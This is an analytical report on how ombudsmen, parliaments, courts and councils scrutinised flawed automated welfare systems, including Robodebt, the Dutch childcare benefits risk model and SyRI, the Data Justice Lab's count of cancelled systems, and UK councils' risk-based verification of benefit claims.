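The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. The anti-corruption commission at first decided to take no action. After complaints, its inspector found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent reviewer ordered an investigation. The investigators questioned more than 40 witnesses in private.

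In National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the commission found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

- Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services manager, intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal.
- Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

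The commission found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct as its governing law defines it. They were Campbell, Morrison, Catherine Halbert of Social Services and Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services.

Wilson's case shows how an ombudsman can ask the right question and still receive a misleading answer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that she had misled the ombudsman's office, or tried to, by leaving the 2014 advice out of the first reply and making three misleading statements in the second. One was that the 2014 lawyers had considered a different proposal.

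The commission did not refer either official for prosecution. It thought there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, partly because prosecutors cannot legally use what the two had told its investigators.

### Whether technical ignorance mattered

Averaging is simple arithmetic, and people without technical training saw its flaw early. Colleen Taylor, who worked on these cases at Human Services, raised concerns with her managers in early 2016. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, wrote to the minister that December about the errors averaging was causing. Discussing one minister, the Royal Commission said it "did not take a genius" to see that averaging would often be wrong.

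Several ministers knew that averaging could produce inaccurate debts and left it in place. One was Michael Keenan, who took over the scheme in late 2017. But his department told him that the legal basis was sound and that the Ombudsman had endorsed the system's accuracy. He needed a candid account of the legal advice far more than training in data matching.

Some kinds of ignorance did matter. The two officials who developed the idea were not lawyers and had misread a section of the benefits law that permits averaging only in specific circumstances. Critics and defenders also argued over the wrong number. About 80% of the first letters led to a debt, so journalists and campaigners called the other 20% an error rate. Glenn correctly wrote that it wasn't one. Those letters were unnecessary inquiries, and the serious errors were among the 80% that led to bills. It would have been more useful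 to ask how many of those bills matched a calculation from payslips, and Human Services had run a comparison of that sort in 2014. A statistician on the Ombudsman's staff might have asked for it, but so might a careful caseworker.

Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asks the government to make business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny and to consider setting up a body to audit automated decisions. Publishing the rules would have added little in 2017, because campaigners already understood income averaging. Other recommendations address what went wrong more directly. They include attaching legal advice to Cabinet proposals, publishing significant tribunal decisions and giving officials a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. A later bill took up the duty to help the Ombudsman.

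### Should the Ombudsman have asked an outside lawyer?

The Royal Commission criticised Glenn's office for neither obtaining outside legal advice nor recommending that the department do so. The Commission thought the office had failed to confront a fundamental issue in its own investigation. The office has stressed the deception, saying in *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2023) that officials had not engaged in good faith and had hampered its ability to decide whether the scheme was lawful.

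Both points are true, but the deception was incomplete. From 1 March 2017 the investigators had two opinions from the same department that contradicted each other, and a ministerial brief that mentioned a change in the law that had never happened. Glenn had doubts at the time. According to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023), he told the Royal Commission that he should have referred the department to a tribunal, and the final report omitted questions about legality that had appeared in a draft. His office also had the power to compel answers.

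The way the Ombudsman's office worked with the Department of Human Services made a challenge less likely. InDaily's *Robodebt officials 'co-wrote' Ombudsman's report* (2022) says a former senior official admitted trying to influence the report. Human Services staff thought its contents were negotiable, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that anybody in the Ombudsman's office had told them otherwise.

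The other legal advice on averaging gives some idea of what an outside lawyer would have said.

| Date | Who advised | View of averaging | What happened to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers | May not be consistent with the law | Left out of the Cabinet proposal and the first reply to the Ombudsman |
| Early 2017 | Social Services' own lawyers | Allowed as a last resort | Sent to the Ombudsman |
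| January 2017 | Human Services' own lawyers | Could find only weak arguments for it | Not sent to the Ombudsman |
| August 2018 | Clayton Utz | Not allowed | Stayed in draft |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers in the Masterton case | No legal basis | Led, slowly, to the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | Solicitor-General | Cannot prove a debt without evidence of steady income | Averaging ended in November |

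Everyone outside the two departments who gave formal advice on income averaging found against it. An independent opinion in March 2017 would very probably have done the same, and would have cost little compared with the scheme.

Groves agrees that the Ombudsman deserved strong criticism, but asks whether staying silent on legality was a mistake the office was entitled to make. The question has some merit, because an ombudsman cannot give a binding ruling on the law, and the head of Social Services had assured Glenn in writing that the scheme met legal requirements. But Glenn could have left the legal question open, reported that the department held conflicting advice, and recommended that the government ask the Solicitor-General. If he thought that went too far, he could at least have left out the sentence saying that the rules captured the law. The criticism of his office therefore seems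 fair, although officials who set out to mislead it deserve more of the blame.

It is much less certain that a better report would have stopped the scheme. The government had no duty to follow the Ombudsman's recommendations, and later that year it rejected the Senate committee's. But a better report would have deprived the government of its best answer to critics and given people contesting their debts an official document to cite.

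### What hindsight can and cannot show

The Royal Commission was well placed to establish who had which document and when. Its evidence that officials withheld the 2014 advice comes from emails and drafts, so it does not depend on witnesses' memories of events years earlier.

People's beliefs are harder to establish, and the two inquiries disagreed about them. The Royal Commission found that Withnell had set out to mislead Cabinet. The anti-corruption investigators had the same documents, and Withnell admitted to them that he had always known the plan involved averaging. Even so, they were not satisfied that he had meant to mislead the Cabinet committee, because colleagues might have persuaded him that legislation was unnecessary. The Royal Commission also found that Halbert had knowingly misled the Ombudsman, or that her conduct had that effect, but the later inquiry did not find her conduct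 corrupt.

Hindsight also makes the early warnings look clearer. The Royal Commission treated the 2014 legal advice as plainly stating that averaging was unlawful, but the lawyers had written that it "may not be" consistent with the law. A busy reader in 2015 could have taken this as a risk to manage. That defence is weaker for Wilson, who agreed in evidence that another warning, which a colleague emailed to her in January 2015, was unequivocal.

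The record of parliamentary scrutiny is less complete because parliamentary privilege limited how the Royal Commission could use evidence from the Senate inquiry and a national audit. One disaster also cannot show how often scrutiny bodies miss flawed systems, because governments rarely hold royal commissions into schemes that an ombudsman quietly corrected or into flawed schemes that nobody has noticed.

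## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal: evidence from parliamentary inquiries

Dutch parents who work or study can claim childcare benefit, which covers between a third and 96% of the cost, depending on their income. The tax authority pays it in advance, based on the parents' own estimates, and works out the final amount later. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) reports that the authority wrongly treated an estimated 26,000 recipients as fraudsters between 2012 and 2018. It ordered many of them to repay tens of thousands of euros. *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (DutchNews.nl, 2024) reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

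Robodebt was a single fixed rule. The Dutch tax authority had a harsh fixed rule for repayments too, but it also used a trained model to choose whom to check and a team to search for fraud by hand. Members of parliament had plenty of warning about the rule but almost no information about the model, so the Dutch case is a good test of whether lay scrutiny bodies fail because they lack information.

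### How the model chose whom to check

The tax authority used its "risk classification model" for childcare and housing benefit from April 2013 to November 2019. A manager from the consultancy Deloitte worked on its development for three of those years, and MPs later questioned him about it in a public hearing, Tweede Kamer (2023). The fullest account of how it worked comes from the Dutch data protection authority, in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, published in July 2020. The process had five steps:

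1. Analysts and enforcement staff picked several dozen indicators to offer the model. These included the distance between home and childcare, and whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.
2. They gave the software examples of applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It calculated which indicators best separated the two groups and produced a scorecard with points for each answer. Staff regularly repeated this with new examples.
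3. Every month, before payments went out, the model used the scorecard to give each application a risk score between 0 and 1. The closer an application was to past incorrect ones, the higher its score.
4. Officials received the highest-scoring cases to check by hand. The tax authority could hold back payment in the meantime, and usually asked the parents for documents.
5. An official decided whether the parents were entitled to the money, without being able to see why the model had picked them.

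A scorecard from May 2018 gave Dutch applicants 8 points and everyone else −1. The head of the benefits office told investigators that not being Dutch raised an applicant's risk score, so more points evidently meant less risk. She added, correctly, that nationality alone could not produce a high risk score, but foreign applicants often had other characteristics that raised theirs. One was a recently issued citizen service number, which officials had included to estimate how long somebody had lived in the country.

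In April 2022 the government published *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, which compares the childcare applicants whom the model selected with all recipients. Most of the figures are averages for 2015 to 2019.

| | Selected for checking | All recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch nationality | 79% | 96% |
| Applicant's yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Has a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Median age of citizen service number | 2 years | 28 years |

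People without Dutch nationality made up 21% of those selected but 4% of recipients. The government pointed out that poorer families receive the largest benefits and so risk the largest repayments. This explains part of the pattern, but not why the scorecard included a question about nationality.

The tax authority removed that question in October 2018 because it no longer improved the predictions. Officials later found that 21% of the 1,000 highest scores from one month in 2019 still belonged to people who were not Dutch, compared with less than 5% of the remaining applicants. An MP who asked that year whether the model used nationality could have received a truthful "no" without learning whom it was selecting. Eerste Kamer (2024), a document from the Dutch senate's files, describes the effect of the citizen-number indicator as discriminatory too.

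None of this shows how often the model was right. The government's analysis does not give the share of selected applications that contained a real error. It recommends random samples and control groups for future models, which would have provided that figure. Even a count of confirmed errors would have been hard to interpret, because officials judged cases very strictly and then trained the model on their conclusions. If they marked an application as incorrect over a missing document, the model would have become better at finding parents with incomplete paperwork, who were not necessarily fraudsters.

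### The repayment rule and the manual fraud hunt

A high score by itself led to a delay and a request for documents. Parents lost far more money through the repayment rule, which did not involve machine learning.

Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves and prove it. Until October 2019, the tax authority read the benefits law as requiring a family to return the whole year's benefit if any of this proof was missing. For example, a family that received €12,000 and paid €2,700 of its €3,000 share would have owed the full €12,000, while a proportionate approach might have reclaimed a tenth of it. In some cases the authority reclaimed about €30,000 a year for several years, according to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021). The Commission, a group of constitutional experts who advise the Council of Europe, wrote the opinion at the Dutch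 parliament's request.

Officials could also label parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which disqualified them from an affordable payment plan. They did this automatically when parents owed more than €3,000, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received the label, and it was unjustified in 94% of cases.

Manual fraud investigations began in 2013, when the tax authority set up a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to investigate organisers. The team often targeted childminding agencies and assumed that 80% of an agency's customers were guilty. In the CAF 11 case, it stopped benefits for whole groups of parents at one agency and eventually found no fraud. Officials also searched by nationality. After a warning about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.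 Separately, staff kept a watchlist by hand and, for a long time, checked every application or change from anyone on it.

Accounts of the scandal often confuse the algorithm, officials' manual searches, and the wrongful treatment of parents as fraudsters. Bouwmeester writes that the algorithm treated a second nationality as a sign of fraud, but the data protection authority examined the scorecards and found that it counted Dutch citizens with a second nationality simply as Dutch. Officials did use second nationalities in their manual searches, which is probably where the confusion began. The model led to about 26,000 manual checks on childcare claims from 2014 to 2019, which coincidentally matches the estimated number of parents wrongly treated as fraudsters. These were not the same people, since some went through several checks and many victims never had a high score.

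Removing the model would not have prevented the scandal, because CAF and the watchlist would still have sent parents into the all-or-nothing system. Under a proportionate repayment rule, the model would still have discriminated, but a mistake would have cost a family much less. The junior finance minister, Alexandra van Huffelen, made a similar point in a December 2021 letter to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). She wrote that the people the model selected were more likely to face a large correction because officials then applied the law too strictly.

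She also wrote in the letter that officials had not used the model to select parents through CAF investigations. This was incomplete, because the tax authority had already told the data protection authority that CAF staff looked up risk scores to add to their fraud leads. Four months later, after questions from journalists, the government acknowledged that the scores had gone to a screening team that helped to start CAF investigations. Officials had also used them to choose addresses for inspection and in a project on terrorist financing. The government then hired PwC to check whether it had now found everything (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2023).

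### The Ombudsman's warnings

The National Ombudsman reported on the benefits system well before most politicians took an interest. In 2013 his office described what repayments did to vulnerable people, and in 2015 it asked the tax authority to consider individual circumstances. In August 2017 he published *No power play but fair play*, about 232 families in the CAF 11 case. He called their treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation.

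This report was far better than the one Australia's Ombudsman had published on Robodebt four months earlier. The Dutch Ombudsman did not endorse the system and told parliament plainly that officials were mistreating innocent people. Yet the tax authority left the families to apply for compensation instead of offering it, and the all-or-nothing approach lasted another two years. Bouwmeester finds that only a few MPs took significant action on the Ombudsman's findings, so a candid report evidently isn't enough if the people who can act on it don't.

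The Ombudsman also came close to examining the model. In February 2018 he opened an investigation into the risk profiles that the tax authority used to select childcare claims. Officials assured him that a second nationality or a migration background was not a reason for selection. The statement about second nationality was literally correct, but until October 2018 the model scored people on whether they had Dutch nationality. He dropped the investigation in December 2018, while the data protection authority continued its own.

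### The legal memo and what parliament received

In 2017 the tax authority's chief legal adviser, Sandra Palmen, concluded in an internal memo about CAF 11 that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. Officials did not put the memo in the file where it belonged, and they left it out of the factsheets they prepared for the junior minister in 2019. After specifically asking for the memo, Parliament received a version in October 2020 with the most important passages blacked out. MPs saw the full text only that December.

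The government routinely refused MPs' requests for documents on the grounds that these contained officials' personal views on policy. This exemption came from the freedom of information law, which is meant for the general public. Ministers also gave parliament incomplete information for years about the use of second nationality. The Venice Commission criticised the obstruction of MPs from the governing parties in particular, and DutchNews.nl (2021) quotes its view that colleagues should not treat such MPs as disloyal for asking questions.

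Officials kept both the Palmen memo and the 2014 legal advice on Robodebt from the people who were supposed to question the schemes. In both countries the most useful document was a few pages of legal reasoning that any MP could have followed.

### The courts

Parents who sued sometimes won in the lower courts. The tax authority then appealed to the Council of State, whose judicial division is the highest court for most disputes with the government. That court upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years, so the tax authority could tell critics that the law left it no choice, and MPs had less reason to think officials were misusing it.

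On 23 October 2019 the same court reversed its position, although the text of the law had not changed. It ruled that the law allowed officials to decide how much to reclaim, and that the consequences had to be proportionate. Its president later acknowledged that the court had gone along with the system for too long. The judges may have lacked some of the facts, because the tax authority seems to have left its general instructions out of the case files, but they could see the size of the repayments in each case.

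The Council of State also has a separate division that advises on draft laws. Before parliament passed the 2005 law, that division warned that it could cause grave injustices without a general hardship clause, which lets officials depart from a rule when the result would be unreasonable. Another part of the Council later upheld the law's strict application in court.

### Three years of questions about nationality

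The data protection authority is a specialist regulator, so its investigation shows what a body with more power and expertise could get from the same officials. According to the tax news site Nextens, a childminding agency in Eindhoven noticed a spreadsheet in 2016 in which the tax authority recorded parents' second nationalities. The regulator received a tip-off about this in April 2017 and asked the tax authority for an explanation.

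In July 2017 the tax authority replied that it had no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants, and that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. Both statements were wrong. In April 2019 the head of the benefits office conceded that the first was incorrect and the second was not entirely complete. The regulator's staff visited the office that month, opened the benefits system and found a record listing a person as both Dutch and Turkish. They also obtained eight scorecards. An employee, citing privacy rules, had deleted the results of many nationality searches, so the regulator could not establish how often officials had run them.

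The regulator concluded in July 2020 that the tax authority had broken privacy law in three ways, and that its use of nationality in the model and in fraud investigations was discriminatory. It later fined the authority €2.75 million. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* reports that the regulator's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the tax authority had put investigators on the wrong track several times.

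Although the regulator had a legal right to inspect the system itself, its investigation took three years. By the time it published its findings, the tax authority had removed the nationality question and stopped using the model. Because of the report, people had to answer for what had happened, but the record does not show that the investigation stopped the model. The authority's managers did not approve a data protection impact assessment (a review of privacy risks) until March 2021, more than a year after the model's last run.

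### How the facts came out

The Venice Commission credits the parents' lawyers with starting the process that exposed the scandal. One of them, Eva González Pérez, represented families from the CAF 11 case. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws then investigated, and their stories gave MPs something specific to ask about. Two MPs, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept sending questions when the answers did not make sense. Omtzigt belonged to a governing party, so colleagues could accuse him of disloyalty.

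These people all began with parents who had lost their benefits and could not find out why, rather than with the model. This was fire-alarm oversight, and it eventually worked because the losses were large enough for families to hire lawyers and talk to reporters. Parents whom the model had flagged unfairly, but whose payments resumed after a few weeks, had much less reason to complain.

An advisory committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner proposed compensation for the CAF 11 parents in 2019. It also asked who the model's highest scorers were. In response, the tax authority calculated the figures on the top 1,000 in November 2019, the month it stopped using the model, but the timing alone does not prove that the question led to the decision.

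Parliament learned much more about the model after the scandal had become a crisis. Van Huffelen published it in November 2021 at the lower house's request. Within days, MPs asked how much weight it had given each indicator, and she replied that nobody could say, because the indicators affected one another and the weights kept changing. She promised an analysis of the people it had selected, which became the government's April 2022 report. The report was a better answer than a list of weights would have been, because MPs could read the results without understanding the model.

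### The 2020 and 2024 parliamentary reports

The lower house has investigated the scandal twice. In July 2020 it set up a small committee to question ministers and officials in public about childcare benefit. That December the committee published *Unprecedented injustice*, which concluded that "fundamental principles of the rule of law have been violated" (quoted by the Associated Press). The committee blamed the tax authority, but also the courts and the legislators who had passed a law that left no room for individual circumstances. The cabinet resigned four weeks later.

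The second investigation, which began in February 2022, was a full parliamentary inquiry, the house's strongest instrument. Its committee covered fraud policy across the benefits system and held 40 public hearings in autumn 2023. An election that November removed five of its eight members, so the other three finished the work. Their findings appear in English in the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024).

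| | *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) | *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | What happened to parents who claimed childcare benefit? | How could it happen, and what was wrong with fraud policy in general? |
| Finding about parliament | It passed a harsh law | It also pushed for harsh fraud policy and failed in its oversight |
| Finding about the courts | They failed to protect parents | They knew of the devastating results and ignored them |

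The 2020 committee had already criticised an overheated political demand to fight fraud. The later committee went further and wrote that MPs and journalists had "played a driving role" in making the policy tougher. It also thought the underlying problems remained and a similar scandal could happen again at any time.

MPs wrote both reports and had an obvious interest in blaming officials who hid things, which makes the criticism of parliament more believable. But when a committee blames all three branches of government, no individual has much to answer for, and the inquiry's summary does not weigh one failure against another. Neither committee could test whether the repayment rule would have survived if MPs had received the Palmen memo in 2017.

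### SyRI: a law that parliament could read

The Dutch government had another risk-scoring system at the time, System Risk Indication (SyRI), which had a more open legal basis. SyRI combined data from several public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Officials used it in selected neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones.

Parliament passed the enabling law in 2013 with no votes against it and almost no debate. When the Council of State reviewed the detailed regulations the next year, it remarked that it could hardly think of any personal data that SyRI would not be able to use, but the government went ahead.

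Civil rights groups and a trade union federation took the state to court. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, and the government stopped using the system. The government had refused to disclose the risk model, so the judges could not check how it worked, and they treated this secrecy as a reason to rule against the state. They did not need to find a flaw in the software, which suggests that other bodies may not need to understand a system before they can object to it.

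Parliament could have made the same objection in 2013. The model and its indicators were secret, but members could see from the legislation that it covered a wide range of data and imposed no duty to tell people they had been flagged. Cities such as Rotterdam and Amsterdam went on to develop their own welfare models.

### Did parliament lack information or the will to act?

The evidence on the repayment rule suggests that parliament lacked the will to challenge it. Bouwmeester finds that parliamentary control failed both before the law took effect and afterwards. In 2005, MPs accepted the law without a general hardship clause, against the Council of State's advice. Their own documents show that they knew applicants would make mistakes and chose to make applicants bear the risk.

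The clearest case came in 2013, after a criminal gang had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits and then sent them home. The story caused outrage, and the government proposed tougher penalties. The junior finance minister warned that strict rules could hurt innocent people, but most MPs who spoke called for stricter ones. The Council of State warned that the bill would weaken claimants' legal position and that parliament was moving too fast to examine it properly. Both chambers passed the bill unanimously within six months of the debate on the Bulgarian case.

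Later warnings met a similar response. In addition to the Ombudsman's reports, four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. The few MPs who pursued the matter had the same published reports as their colleagues, so a lack of information cannot explain why the others did not pursue it.

Bouwmeester's argument is weaker on the algorithm. He writes that the 2013 law paved the way for the biased model, but the tax authority had started using the model that April, before parliament passed the law. MPs did not choose to have a nationality question in a scorecard, and nobody told them it was there. They asked good questions about the model once they learned of it, but by then the cabinet had fallen and voters were angry on behalf of the parents. It is much less certain that the parliament of 2013 would have objected,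 since many of its members might have seen the nationality question as a sensible precaution.

Missing information may also explain some of the unwillingness. An MP who read the Ombudsman's 2017 report could reasonably have thought it concerned 232 families and one overzealous team. The court kept confirming that the law required full repayment, and the Palmen memo stayed inside the tax authority. Bouwmeester warns about hindsight, and his document-based study does not try to settle why MPs behaved as they did.

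Even so, the two explanations fit different parts of the scandal. Missing information explains why parliament did nothing about the model for six years, but it explains much less about the repayment rule, which caused most of the financial damage and which any MP could have understood from the warnings already in the public record. The 2024 committee recommended better information and more support for MPs, and the government has since set up a public register of algorithms. These measures could help future parliaments find a biased scorecard, but they would have made little difference to the unanimous vote in 2013, because the Council of State's objections were already attached to the bill.

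## Cancelled systems: an international count and the UK council withdrawals

Royal commissions and parliamentary inquiries look at the schemes that went worst, so they can't show what usually stops a system. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) is a broader count by the Data Justice Lab, a group that studies how governments use data about people. It found 61 systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Robodebt and SyRI are in the count, but most of the others ended with much less publicity. Several UK councils decided that their software was not worth the money.

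### How the researchers counted

From February to September 2020, the team asked academics and campaigners about cancelled systems they knew of, and ran keyword searches for news reports, government documents and websites. They wrote a short account of each case, listed the reasons for cancellation and counted how often each appeared. They studied 12 cases in more depth, four each from fraud detection, child welfare and policing, to compare similar systems in different countries. They interviewed 23 people for these cases, and relied on published documents when they found no one willing to talk.

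This method finds cancellations that somebody has written about. It probably overstates journalists' influence, because searching news reports turns up the cases that interested reporters. The list was also still growing late in the research. *Learning from cancelled systems*, an article Redden and Grant wrote after six months of work, put the total at "more than 50".

Of the 61 cases on the list, 18 are pre-emptive bans or moratoriums rather than cancelled systems. Most of these cover facial recognition, which is software that identifies people by comparing images of their faces. The researchers warn that police in some of these places may already have tried it through trial accounts with the company Clearview AI. Public bodies stopped the other 43 systems, 31 of them (72%) after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development.

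A few entries have little to do with automated decisions. The Australian state of Victoria abandoned a hospital records project after its cost rose from A$240 million to A$566 million. Canada's Phoenix payroll system paid about 150,000 civil servants late or incorrectly, and its entry describes a compensation agreement but gives no shutdown date. These ordinary IT failures increase the count of systems that "didn't work".

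### Why systems ended

| Reason | Cases |
|---|---|
| The agency or government doubted that the system was effective | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
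| Other | 5 |
| The company withdrew the system | 3 |

These figures add up to 147, or about 2.4 reasons per case, so most cancellations had several causes.

Doubts about effectiveness were the most common reason for cancellation, and they often arose when somebody checked the results. The German state of Baden-Württemberg dropped PRECOBS, software that predicts where burglaries will happen, after a four-year trial. Police had found it inefficient, and an outside research institute had found it was not much use for predictions in many areas. Sweden switched off a system that issued warnings to unemployed people and withheld their benefits after a review found that 10–15% of its decisions were wrong.

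An agency may also blame the software or the budget when it has given in to its critics. The Los Angeles police dropped a crime-prediction tool called PredPol in 2020, and their chief said the pandemic had left too little money for it. A campaigner who had fought the tool for years credited the campaign. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to tell from documents how far press coverage influenced a decision. The same is true of protest.

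Systems already in use usually ended under outside pressure. Of the 31, 18 stopped as a result of a government review or a legal challenge, and 17 had attracted critical media coverage. Michigan's unemployment agency, for example, ran a system called MiDAS that spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual pay. A worker who honestly reported 20 hours one week and none the next could look like a fraudster. The agency wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud between 2013 and 2015. Its penalty fund grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $68.8 million in 2014, which gave it little reason to look for mistakes. It stopped the automated fraud findings in September 2015, apparently because of pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit. In 2017, the state legislature passed a law requiring manual fraud checks.

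### How many came from elected bodies

Redden and colleagues did not count the work of elected bodies separately, but it appears in their other categories. Nine of the 19 legal actions were city councils passing local laws against facial recognition or predictive policing. The other ten were court challenges, eight of them successful. The reviewers included two senate committees, one Canadian and one Australian, alongside inspectors general, privacy commissioners and Poland's audit office. There were also eight political interventions, which probably include decisions by ministers and mayors as well as by the people who scrutinise them.

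The nine, two and eight cases add up to 19, just under a third of the total, though some may overlap. The number of city bans is also uncertain. The researchers count nine local laws in one place, name 12 cities with facial recognition bans in another, and refer to 13 American cities elsewhere. By any of these counts, bans are the largest part of elected bodies' contribution.

This might mean that elected bodies are better at deciding whether a tool is acceptable than at finding faults in it. A councillor can object to the police tracking everyone who walks past a camera without testing the software. San Francisco was reportedly the first American city to ban facial recognition, in 2019, and others in California, Massachusetts, Oregon and Maine followed.

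But the bans also relied on faults that other people had found. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had shown that facial recognition made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. In August 2019 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, ran photographs of California's state legislators through a facial recognition program, which wrongly matched 26 of them with people in a database of arrest photos. One of the 26, Phil Ting, had introduced a bill to keep the technology off police body cameras for three years, and it became law that October. Legislators could understand the ACLU's result without knowing how the program worked.

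There are fewer examples of lay bodies finding faults, and the best one is ambiguous. The Los Angeles police used a programme called LASER to predict crime. Campaigners asked for a review, and in March 2019 the inspector general reported a lack of oversight and inconsistent criteria. Members of the civilian panel that oversees the police questioned the effectiveness of such programmes at a meeting that April, and the *Los Angeles Times* reported that the force dropped LASER afterwards. This looks like lay scrutiny backed by a professional audit. But another news outlet reported that the police had suspended LASER in August 2018 without telling the public, in which case the panel was asking about a programme that was no longer running.

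Elected bodies don't always judge acceptability well either. The Dutch parliament passed the SyRI law with no votes against it. After a summer of shootings, Toronto's council approved a plan for gunfire-detecting microphones, although some members worried that the microphones could pick up conversations. The city later dropped the plan over legal concerns. In the American cities, campaigners had argued for bans for years before councils voted. A ban is also easier when no department has built its work around the tool and no benefit payments depend on it.

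The count therefore shows that elected bodies ban tools more often than they expose faults, but it does not measure how well they do either. A committee could also usefully ask whether it needs a tool, long before anyone has a model to test. In Massachusetts, the state senate had recommended software to help judges decide whom to release before trial. A special commission rejected the idea in 2019, partly because few defendants in the state miss their court dates, so the software would have had little to improve.

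### Risk-based verification of benefit claims

Four of the UK withdrawals involved risk-based verification of benefit claims. English councils handle claims for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes pay their rent, and for help with council tax. Under risk-based verification, software gives each claim a risk score, usually low, medium or high. Low-risk claimants have to prove very little, while staff check high-risk claims more thoroughly. The score does not decide whether anyone is entitled to money, but wrongly scoring an honest claim as high-risk can delay payment while the claimant looks for documents.

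The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already used this approach for some of its own benefits. In guidance S11/2011, it invited all councils to adopt the approach from April 2012 (DWP, *Housing Benefit subsidy circulars 2011*, 2011). The privacy campaign group medConfidential (2020) identifies Leeds as one of the first councils to adopt it voluntarily. Leeds reported on the scheme to its audit committee in 2012.

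The guidance required any council that wanted to use the scheme to write a policy covering the risk profiles, the checks for each category and the minimum number of claims to check. Councillors had to approve the policy, with a covering report confirming that the council's chief finance officer agreed. The department thought it good practice for an audit committee to examine the policy as well, but said it "should not be made public due to the sensitivity of its contents". The department repeated the rules on councillor approval and secrecy in DWP's *HB Bulletin G1/2016* (2016).

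The department had an understandable reason to require secrecy, because a fraudster who knew the risk categories could write a claim to fit the low-risk one. But secrecy also kept councillors from consulting the people most likely to notice a problem. A welfare adviser might have known that tenants with irregular wages would struggle to produce the extra documents, but could not comment on a policy that the council had to keep private. The rule did not always work, since North Tyneside's public archive includes a draft of its policy.

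Bristol's officers wrote that the risk categorisations "are confidential to the supplier", so councils did not know why a claim had landed in a particular category. Councillors could approve extra checks for high-risk claims even though nobody at the council could explain what made a claim high-risk. They might also have been unable to judge the results from the policy alone. The department required a baseline, meaning figures from before the scheme that a council could compare with later ones, but DWP (2015) told councils that the policy did not have to include it because it might change. If the policy left it out, a councillor who wanted to know whether the scheme was working would have had to know to ask for it.

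"Members' approval" did not necessarily mean scrutiny. Cabinet members are councillors too, and they often gave the approval:

- Oxford's executive board approved the policy in 2012. Oxford City Council's *Housing Benefit Risk Based Verification Policy* lists this as a key decision, because it involved at least £750,000 in spending, income or savings, and names a scrutiny committee as responsible for it.
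- In Cambridge, a single executive councillor approved minor changes in 2015. The entry in Cambridge City Council's *Risk Based Verification Review* (2015) classes the decision as non-key and adds "Not currently requested for pre-scrutiny".

The Cambridge committee might have learned something useful from a review of a scheme already running, but the entry would have given it little reason to ask for one. The description mentions only that "some minor changes are required to improve the current arrangements".

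### How the councils gave it up

Redden and colleagues found four councils that had dropped risk-based verification by September 2020. Gedling, in Nottinghamshire, did so a year later.

| Council | Ended | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| North Tyneside | 2019 | It often rated low-risk claims as high-risk, without giving a reason, and delayed payments |
| Unnamed council | 2019 or 2020 | It saved no significant time or postage, and the number of claims was about to fall |
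| Unnamed council | 2019 or 2020 | The software was expensive and the council needed to save money |
| Bristol | 2020 | It did not save the expected staff time or speed up claims much |
| Gedling | 2021 | The supplier was withdrawing the service |

Only North Tyneside gave a reason that concerned harm to claimants. It stopped using a system that had delayed payments to an unknown number of people. If nobody had counted them, a committee that asked about false positives in 2018 might not have received an answer.

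The others mostly judged the scheme by whether it saved money, which was the reason for buying it. A scoring tool can pass that test and still treat people unfairly, because a council saves the same staff time on low-risk claims whether or not the high-risk group is full of honest tenants. DWP took a similar view when it asked councils about the scheme's effectiveness and efficiency in its *Local Authority Insight Survey*. Council staff could judge efficiency from their own experience, but they would have needed to follow up individual claims to know how often the score was wrong.

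None of the reasons in the table refers to questions from a scrutiny committee. Bristol's last contract may have been too small to prompt any. Contracts Finder (2018), the government's website for public contracts, lists it at £130,000 over two and a half years, including a separate website for landlords. Some councils would count a contract of that value as a key decision and others would not. In Gedling, one cabinet member approved the cancellation, and Gedling Borough Council recorded it as neither a key decision nor subject to call-in.

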